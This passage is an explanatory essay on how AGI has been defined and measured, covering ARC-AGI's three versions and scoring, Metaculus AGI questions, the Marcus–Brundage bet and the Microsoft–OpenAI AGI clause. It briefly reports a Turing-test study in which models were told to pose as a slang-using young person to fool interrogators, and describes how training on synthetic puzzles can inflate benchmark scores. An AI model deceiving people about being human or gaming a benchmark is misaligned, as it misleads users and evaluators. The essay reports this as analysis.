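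In 2019 Chollet claimed that the test could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and allow fair comparisons between people and machines. But he set no score at which a machine would count as an AGI, and his paper included a section on the test's weaknesses and how to refine it.

The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations, and similar methods dominated for the next three years. Language models improved on most benchmarks during this time as developers added data and computing power, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 improved little. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that now runs the tests. Its contest offered a grand prize for reaching 85%. The best entry that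 year scored 53.5% using test-time training, in which a model trains further on the examples in a puzzle before answering it.

OpenAI passed 85% in December 2024, outside the contest, with a preview of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The preview scored 75.7% within the foundation's spending limit, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The public never got to use the preview, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

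When Chollet announced the preview's result, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 did not amount to AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He still considered the result a real advance, because scaling up earlier language models had not produced anything like it. Later models removed any doubt that AI systems could score this high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

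### ARC-AGI-2: the same grids, harder rules

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. A puzzle might require several rules in sequence, or use shapes as symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. People take about 300 seconds on average, ten times as long as on the first version. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the test, describes its aim as measuring higher levels of fluid intelligence more finely.

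This version also had a proper human baseline. The foundation tested more than 400 people in person, and for every puzzle it used, at least two of them had found the solution within two attempts. This doesn't show how the average person would perform. AI Engineer, in notes on a talk by the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, likewise says that people could solve every task, but not every participant solved them all.

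At launch, ARC Prize (2025) described its tasks as relatively easy for humans and hard or impossible for AI, and said they exposed gaps that scaling alone would not close. On that description, a pass would mean that one such gap had closed. eWeek listed first scores of 0.0% for Claude 3.7, 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In May 2025, the best models reached about 3%.

The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams, and the winner scored 24% on the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identified the refinement loop as the main advance. In this loop, a system repeatedly improves a candidate program for one puzzle using feedback on how well it works. Commercial models soon did much better than the contest entries. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, which left little room to separate the best models. The foundation had already decided to end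 its ARC-AGI-2 contest after 2026.

The design of the first two versions may have made this easier. According to eWeek, the foundation had calibrated the public and private evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2 to follow the same distribution, so that scores on them would be comparable. This also meant that training on enough puzzles like the public ones would prepare a model well for the private ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could do this. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of puzzles, very little in the private set would be unfamiliar to the model.

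The foundation believes that something like this happened with both versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini had been trained on a lot of ARC material, but it does not show how much of its score came from that, or whether other models benefited similarly.

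ARC Prize (2026) also credits the first two versions with predicting and tracking major advances, from reasoning models to coding agents. This claim is fairly well supported for ARC-AGI-1, since scores stayed low through years of scaling and jumped when models began to reason. It is harder to assess for ARC-AGI-2 if training on similar puzzles produced part of the rise in scores, because better reasoning would have raised them at about the same time.

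### A model that knows only grids

A small model can score well on ARC-AGI-1 if it is trained specifically for the test. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, published by the IT company Cognizant in September 2026, describes a model with 75 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. Leading language models have billions or more. Cognizant trained the model from scratch on ARC data alone and reports that it solves about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, with two answers allowed for each. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor.

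The model's vocabulary consists of ten colours and four marks for the layout of the grids, so it cannot read a sentence or play chess. Its designers built in much of the knowledge of grids that it needed. They gave every cell coordinates to identify its row and column, and added rotated, reflected, recoloured or enlarged copies of the training puzzles. The system also tries each test puzzle in several such forms. It rejects answers that break relationships shared by all the examples, such as the ratio of input size to output size, and ranks the rest.

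The training data included the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, though not the answers that determine the score. Every solver gets to see those examples, and the model still has to apply a rule to a grid whose answer it has not seen. But it works in only one format and with a limited set of concepts. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes another small model trained this way and notes that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. In Chollet's terms, the model's ability is closer to *local generalization*, which means handling new cases of a familiar kind, than to handling entirely new kinds of task.

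A score of 76% on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of generality by itself. A narrow system has now achieved it, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability that a narrow system would score this well, is higher than it may have seemed in 2019. That weakens the evidence from any similar score. Cognizant reported its own result on public puzzles, so it is not strictly comparable with official scores on hidden ones, and 76% is well short of 97.5%. The large models can also write software and discuss poetry, and the evidence that they are more general comes from those abilities rather than from the ARC puzzles.

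ARC-AGI-2 was harder for such systems. Cognizant's model solved about 17% of it, or 22% when eight copies worked together, and Vakde's model solved 7%, compared with 44% of the first version.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026 after a preview in summer 2025, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo an action or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

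Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In a hypothetical game, a player might press a key, see a small square move, and notice that a bar at the edge of the screen gets shorter with every step. The player might guess that the square has to reach an outline of the same shape before the bar runs out, then find on the next level that the square must first change colour. The games therefore test exploring and choosing a goal, as well as the reasoning that the grid puzzles needed. They don't use letters, numbers, familiar symbols or even conventions such as green for "go".

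The designers also tried to prevent the kind of preparation that had worked before. Only 25 games are public, and they are easier than the private ones and share few mechanics with them. Of the private games, 55 are used to test commercial models and 55 are used in the contest. To check that two games were different enough, the foundation looked for a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If one existed, the games probably shared too much. Random play should also solve a level less than once in 10,000 tries, except in the opening levels, which are meant to be easy.

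A specialised program, StochasticGoose, still had some success in the 2025 preview contest, which used three hidden games. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture and concentrated on those. It won with a score of 12.58%, mostly by trying many possibilities until something worked.

### Counting actions

The final scoring system makes this sort of search expensive by comparing the number of actions a machine takes with the number a person needs. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. For each level that the machine completes:

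level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it gets 25% for the level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. A level it does not complete scores zero. The later levels count for more, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10. A machine completes the first in 10 actions, the second in 20 and the third in 40, then gets stuck:

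game score = (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) / 15 ≈ 11%

So this machine completes more than half of the levels but earns only about a ninth of the marks. The overall score is the average over all games. A machine that finished only the first level of every such game, with human efficiency, would score 1/15, or 6.7%, which is more than the leading models scored at launch.

A machine that beats the human baseline can earn up to 115% for a level, which can offset a poor score on another level of the same game. (The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives 115%.) The score for a game still cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a machine that finishes three levels out of five gets at most 40%.

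### Which humans?

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on April 14 the foundation changed the baseline to the median player on each level and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a very strict baseline partly rewarded luck. Second, with each level capped at 100%, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still not reach 100% overall.

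This change can raise a capable player's score considerably. If the second-best person needs 10 actions for a level, the median person 15 and a machine 30, the machine's score for that level rises from 11% to 25%. Scores near zero changed little in absolute terms. Before the change, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the April revision of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, up from 0.25%. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, which an easier rule alone cannot explain. The foundation may have rerun some tests or changed some of the games.

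The paper's baseline for each level is the upper median among only the people who completed it, which is the third-best result out of four or five. If four people finish in 10, 12, 20 and 40 actions, the baseline is 20. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, also describes the baseline as the median among players who completed the level. In one public game, only 2 of 14 players finished, so the baseline for the last level is based on two people who were probably better at the game than most.

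The claim that humans score 100% has a similar limitation. The foundation only considered games that at least two people had fully solved, so its selection guaranteed that every game was solvable. In the published counts for the 25 public games, people fully solved a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder. A typical member of the public would therefore score well below 100%. The comparison is still useful because untrained people solved games on which the models made almost no progress. But a machine that scores 60% may be closer to an ordinary person than it appears.

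### From under 1% to 62.7%

The foundation compares models in its Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every provider and lets a model carry its own notes from one turn to the next. Scores barely moved for the first two months. ddxgz's blog post about the foundation's results, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the next record at 1.5%, around the beginning of June, after which scores rose very quickly.

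| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (after rescoring) |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| About June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The last two figures come from different settings. The foundation had little time, so it tested Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort, while Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with no reasoning effort, so more effort did not always raise its score. With OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%.

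ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. The finding fits the sudden rise in scores better than a slow improvement in search would. It also means that the score now mostly measures how often a model understands a game.

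The score does not include computing cost. The 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, while the human players received roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Leaving cost out is defensible because Chollet's definition concerns how much experience a system needs. But it means a model can match human efficiency on this test while using far more of other resources.

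Chollet had said that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported. He may be right, but the earlier versions suggest that scores could also rise because a company trained its model on large numbers of artificial games in the same style. The foundation tries to discount this kind of preparation, but it cannot see how a company trained its model. The strategy is less effective than it was for the grid puzzles because the public and private games differ, and there is no direct evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic used it. Outsiders cannot tell from the score alone which explanation is correct, and a new set of games in an unfamiliar format would be a better check than more games of the same sort.

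### Were these moving goalposts?

The foundation has twice released a harder test as machines caught up with the old one. It defends what looks like a shifting standard by saying that the tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and describes the gap as a moving target by definition. When Astra's results came out, the foundation repeated that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and added that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world.

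The record mostly supports this answer. Chollet discussed how to refine the test in the paper that introduced it, five years before any machine came close to passing. Each replacement also had its own justification. Models that did well on ARC-AGI-2 scored under 1% on games that untrained people could solve, so they lacked something that people have. A critic who only wanted to deny machines credit would not have needed to find such a task.

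But the foundation's publicity encouraged people to expect more from a pass. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, a web page from the 2025 preview, called the test the first to measure "human-like intelligence in AI". It said that we can declare AGI when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans", and that there is no AGI as long as the gap remains. Read strictly, this makes closing the gap on ARC-AGI-3 necessary for AGI, while the sufficient condition is matching human learning efficiency in general. A reader could easily miss the difference, especially as the score compares a system's learning efficiency with that of humans. The foundation broke no promise, but it could have stated the test's limits as prominently as its ambitions.

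Testers who keep choosing tasks that machines fail may end up with the CAPTCHA-like test that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warned about. The ARC-AGI tests avoid the worst of this problem because they are based on a theory of intelligence. But each new version still targets something machines cannot yet do, so a low first score is partly a result of that choice and is weak evidence of how far away AGI is. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months.

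In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), Knoop proposes that the series can end and the field can declare AGI when the foundation runs out of gaps to test. This is reasonable, but it sets no threshold and depends on how inventive the testers are. They might fail to think of a new test because no gap remains, or because the remaining gaps are hard to turn into a game.

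They do not seem to have run out yet. According to the same interview, work on a fourth version had begun by March 2026 and a fifth was planned. An ARC Prize job advertisement, *Game Platform Engineering Lead*, lists laying the foundations for both among the job's duties. The foundation's September post gives no design or release date for the next test, but it names two abilities that the foundation is thinking about how to evaluate: open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Few members of the public could develop better AI systems, so a test of that ability could not use the kind of human baseline that the series has relied on since 2025.

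## Since 2020: Thresholds fixed in advance by forecasters and bettors

Knoop proposed that the field can declare AGI when testers can no longer find gaps, which leaves the decision to whoever is judging at the time. Forecasters and bettors need firmer criteria so they can settle who was right. Since 2020 they have written criteria that specify the tasks, the required scores, who settles disputes and sometimes a deadline.

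A forecast of AGI needs more than a date to be scored. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the following year in his annual *State of AI Report*, and the last was just "AGI 2027". The Korean blogger Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score it. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and he gave the previous ten two hits, five partial hits and three misses. His rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, not just the easiest, but he can't apply it to "AGI 2027", which has no conditions.

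When the conditions are written down before anyone knows which systems will meet them, neither sceptics nor enthusiasts can add or drop one unnoticed after seeing the results. A deadline sets the point at which a prediction has failed. Without one, a believer can always say that success is close. A bet also gives the opposing party a reason to read the rules closely.

None of this settles what a pass means. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, first defined a system that could do four particular tasks as "an artificial general intelligence" in its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. The site now calls such a system only "weakly general". No system had officially passed when the label changed, so the site looks more like it was conceding that the test was too easy than raising the standard in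 response to a pass.

### The "weakly general" question, clause by clause

Forecasters on this question estimate when a single system will first meet four conditions that should each be easy for a typical college-educated person.

The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest that offered a silver medal to the first program judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation. No program ever won the medal, and the contest last ran in 2019. A similar test would also satisfy the condition, but someone has to decide whether it is similar enough. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weakness can keep asking about it, which a fixed exam does not allow.

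The system must also score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande data set. Answering these questions requires working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "the piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" is the piano, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" is the door. The designers wanted questions that a program could not answer from word statistics, but according to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, statistical methods did far better than they had anticipated. OpenAI reported 87.5% on Winogrande for GPT-4 in 2023. Google had already reported about 96%, enough to meet this requirement taken by itself, for a model that it had trained further on such tasks.

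For the SAT, the American university entrance exam, the system needs a mathematics score at the 75th percentile of students, which was 600 out of 800 in 2016. OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4. The rules also require the system to work only from images of the exam pages and to have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. The limit on training data is a sensible guard against contamination, but only the developer has the records needed to check it. Old exams are widely available on the web, and the leading companies do not publish lists of what they train on, so no outsider could confirm that a model met the limit, however high its score.

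The last condition requires the system to explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game set in underground rooms, after less than 100 hours of play. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little guidance. Programs from OpenAI and Uber explored the rooms between 2018 and 2021, but they practised for billions of frames, while 100 hours of play at 60 frames a second is about 22 million. They had the skill but not the learning speed, a distinction that Chollet's definition of intelligence draws.

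The rules also require one "unified" system to do all four tasks. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress during the video game. This prevents anyone from combining Google's pronoun model with Uber's game player and calling the result general. The AGI Society makes the same point about recent claims for GPT-6 Astra, noting that a single system may not have all the abilities that several systems have shown between them.

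Manifold is a site where people bet, mostly with play money, on questions such as *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* One user bet against this because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system rule. Another refused to bet because the outcome depended on agreement among "industry experts", whom this user considered biased.

Metaculus has a more definite procedure. A demonstration can settle the question, and so can a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system meets the conditions. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. An AI company could therefore probably settle the question with a careful announcement, but none had done so by late July 2026, when the question was still open. This may be partly because nobody gains much from teaching a frontier model to play a game from 1984.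 If so, the delay is weak evidence that the task is beyond current systems.

### Five minutes and a persona

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran the 2025 experiment that GPT-4.5 passed and described it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Their 284 participants were undergraduates and paid online volunteers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. A machine's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator judged it to be the person, so a perfect imitation should win about half.

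Jones and Bergen told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they also told it to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56%. Without it, they won 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, won 23%.

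The persona is human help, like any other part of a harness. It contained no answers, so it helped much less than a chess engine would help a model play chess, and the model still had to stay in character while answering unpredictable questions. But Jones and Bergen, not the model, worked out what sort of person would seem convincing in a short chat, and their choice doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The makers of Eugene Goostman made a similar choice when they presented their program as a 13-year-old boy. GPT-4.5 passed with this persona and failed without it, so an accurate description of the result includes both outcomes.

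The interrogators also seem not to have questioned very hard. ELIZA understands nothing, yet it won almost a quarter of its games. People picked GPT-4.5 over an actual human 73% of the time, so whatever they took as signs of humanity misled them. A pass in these conditions shows that a model can be charming and casual for five minutes. Whether it would satisfy the Loebner clause is a matter of judgement, and a sceptic could argue that it would not, because the clause includes the word "reliably".

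### A harder set of four

In August 2020, Metaculus opened a second question with higher requirements, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces its rules. One unified system must again do all the tasks, which need only be possible for "at least some humans".

The Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. The judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour humans and to unmask the machine. A single well-designed demonstration is enough. The 2025 experiment falls well short of these conditions because its tests were text only and lasted five minutes.

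The system must also assemble a detailed one-eighth-scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people. The developers may give it suitable robot arms. Nobody appears to have published such a demonstration. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives advice on AI-related careers, says this condition makes the definition too strict in one respect, because an AI could do remote jobs or scientific research without being able to build the model. It also considers the definition too loose, because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas.

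For breadth of knowledge, the rules use MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. The system needs an average of 90% and at least 75% in every subject. OpenAI reported an average of about 92% for its o1 model in 2024, so the average is no longer an obstacle. The minimum for each subject may still be one, because some of the questions contain errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. Where the official answer is wrong, a model that knew virology perfectly could lose marks that a model that had memorised the official answers would get.

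The remaining task is to solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each. A program has to pass every test to count as a solution. Developers have mostly moved on to newer coding benchmarks, so there is no widely cited score at this level, though current models might reach it. A benchmark that falls out of use can leave a criterion unmet, much as a contest that closes can.

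These rules are much more exact than "AGI", but making them exact in 2020 meant guessing which tests people would still be running years later and whether the answer keys were right. Some people also doubt that a system that passes will be AGI. In April 2026, bettors on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of "yes" at 76%, but only seven people had bet, so the figure is weak evidence of general opinion.

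### Why the forecast keeps receding

The middle forecast on each question, the community median, is the date by which forecasters collectively see an even chance of success.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | not yet open |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| July–August 2025 | May 2, 2027 | July 2032 |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 |
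| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | October 2032 |

The Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) gives the July 2023 figure and puts it about 25 years earlier than the early 2020 forecast. Language models improved greatly between the two forecasts. The 2025 medians come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), and the 2026 medians come from Metaculus' list of open questions.

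From July 2023 to July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved about 31 months later. That date was about 30 months away at the start of the period, 21 months away in July 2025 and 25 months away at the end. A median can move later without anyone changing their mind about AI, so the shift does not necessarily mean that forecasters were losing confidence.

In July 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance of success before December 28, 2025, 50% before May 2, 2027 and 75% before May 9, 2030. When the end of December passed without success, the first 25% was gone. The new median is the date that splits the remaining 75% in half:

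25% + (75% / 2) = 62.5% of the original probability

That is halfway between the 50% and 75% marks. If the probability is spread evenly between them, the new median falls around November 2028. The actual median in the summer of 2026 was a few months earlier, so the forecasters may even have become slightly more optimistic.

Metaculus also seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI, according to 80,000 Hours. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting political events, gave a median estimate of only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, under what 80,000 Hours describes as the same definition. They answered before ChatGPT came out, so the difference reflects the timing of the survey as well as the people surveyed.

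### Marcus's tests and the bet with Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, has proposed several lists of tests. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would not reach AGI by 2029. He named five tasks: following a film, following a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long programs without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stakes to $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, but Musk did not accept.

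Musk later predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered to bet against that as well, with an investor putting up most of the money. Musk's prediction went well beyond AGI as most people define it, so it required harder tests.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, sets out the terms. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. They agreed that eight passes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

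At these odds, Brundage would need a 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, chance of winning to break even on average. Both men have promised to donate the money whoever wins, so neither has much to lose. Marcus has also asked readers not to infer his own confidence from the odds, which reflect Brundage's. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. The same page showed a 99% chance that AI would read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance for the task with mathematical proofs. Forecasters could therefore be confident about individual tasks and still doubt that AI would manage eight of them in three years.

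Marcus and Brundage left out cooking and other physical tasks so that the result would not depend on robotics. The table lists their ten tasks in order, with the closest evidence available by autumn 2026.

| Task | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, summarise it without spoilers and explain its characters | No known trial |
| 2. Do the same for new novels | Tests of novel comprehension exist, but not on the bet's terms |
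| 3. Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality with no invented facts | No known trial |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Partial: 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which has only small grid games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | No known trial; lawyers have filed AI-written briefs with invented cases |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | AI agents write long programs, but no known trial shows them to be bug-free |
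| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction books | No known trial |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No known trial |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Unsettled: a proposed proof by an OpenAI model |
| 10. Turn mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | Partial: one important proof, but no full trial |

Most of the list is therefore untested as written. The strongest new evidence concerns the last two tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The AGI Society reports that an internal model produced the proof, that OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it, and that independent mathematicians still had to examine it. If they confirm the proof, judges would have to decide whether it is paradigm-shifting, as the bet requires, and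 how much people contributed.

After the mathematician Daniel Litt questioned the original wording of the tenth task, Marcus and Brundage agreed on a more exact test. The AI would have to convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and succeed on all 20. A system that handled 95% of papers correctly would pass only about 36% of the time.

Other tasks are not specified in such detail. A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, will have broad discretion and perhaps months to decide. This is sensible for questions such as what counts as Oscar-calibre, which no formula would settle, but it leaves much of the criterion to the judges rather than the written text. One reader complained that the rules do not mention repeatability, so a single good brief might count even if the next ten contained invented cases. The wording of some tasks partly addresses this, such as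 the requirement that the code be "reliably" free of bugs.

Unusually, Marcus and Brundage also say how much human help they will accept. A pass should use no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Ten person-weeks is enough to build quite an elaborate harness. The winning AI can't be ten completely separate systems, but people may tailor it to each task to some degree, since a human screenwriter has also seen films and studied screenplays. The judges may also comment on how general the successful systems are, so a heavily tailored pass may count for less.

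### Is the bar above human level?

Many readers objected that the bet asks for more than AGI, because almost nobody could write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. One put the share of people who couldn't at 99.99999%. Several versions of this objection appear below Marcus and Brundage's announcement, where Marcus discussed how judges should treat ambiguous films but doesn't seem to have answered the objection.

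They partly anticipate it in their announcement, where they describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring expertise, and four as at the limits of the most proficient humans. They also explain that the bet's list combines tasks from two earlier essays, one about criteria for AGI and the other about AI that equals leading humans.

The objection has force because the threshold is eight passes. An AI that could do everything except write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay or make a Nobel-calibre discovery would score only seven, so Brundage cannot win unless AI succeeds at one or more of those three tasks. A well-educated adult would not get eight either, so eight passes are not a necessary condition for AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. A win for Marcus in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that AGI has not arrived. But eight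 passes could still be strong evidence that it has, which is all that Marcus and Brundage claimed. Marcus referred to the same criteria in September 2026, when he disputed a claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

### Profits, panels and occupations

Microsoft, the largest outside investor in OpenAI, had contractual rights to OpenAI's technology that would shrink once OpenAI reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft a financial reason to deny it. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed to count AGI as reached once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

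Profits are far easier to check than intelligence, but like other economic criteria, they don't establish generality, because a narrow system can make a lot of money. A fully general system might also earn less than $100 billion if several competitors sold similar systems and drove the price down.

In October 2025 the companies turned to an expert panel instead. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until the panel verified AGI. A panel avoids having an interested party declare AGI. But the announcement did not say what test the panel would use, and experts who disagree about what AGI means would still disagree as panel members.

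The panel lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) presented the amended agreement of April 27 as providing flexibility and certainty. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the amended agreement removed the AGI clause and gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence until 2032, however far the technology advances. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* adds that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run until 2030, up to a total cap and regardless of technical progress. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) notes that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce AGI.

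OpenAI and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, had thus replaced a definition with dates. The Decoder reports that the immediate reason for the negotiations was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon. Exame says that the change spares Microsoft from depending on an abstract concept that is difficult to prove. Given the Amazon plan, the episode is only modest evidence that the companies found the definition unworkable.

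Forecasters have also tried to define AGI by the work it can do, in much more detail than OpenAI's charter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

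The word "every" makes this standard very demanding. An AI could beat the best lawyers, programmers and accountants and still fail because of one other occupation, such as air traffic control. The cost limit also excludes a working system that no employer could afford. But the institute fixed the comparison at human performance in 2025, so the standard won't rise as professionals learn to use AI.

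The Forecasting Research Institute used its own panel as the judge. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists under this definition. This avoids testing every occupation, but panelists must predict their colleagues' opinions as well as technology. Such questions are also easy to misread. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct how it presented an earlier question in this form.

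In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, a median year of 2050. Someone who held exactly these views would see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because half of 80% is 40%. The experts put the 75% point at 2065 on the same assumption, which implies an even chance overall by around 2057.

### Twenty years from a change of question

Much of the gap between Metaculus' 2028 for weakly general AI and the experts' 2050 comes from the difference between two milestones, learning an old video game and outperforming top professionals in every office job. Some forecasters use other milestones. Lee notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will be able to take over the coding at an AI company, and that one of its leaders gives 2028. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warns that people who discuss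 "timelines" are often talking about different things. He is interested in AI that fully automates AI research, and he puts the chance of that in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

These forecasts come from different people, so they do not show how much the criterion alone matters. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the same panel that forecast AGI when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, compared with 2050 and 2047 for AGI. The change of criterion moved each group's median by about two decades.

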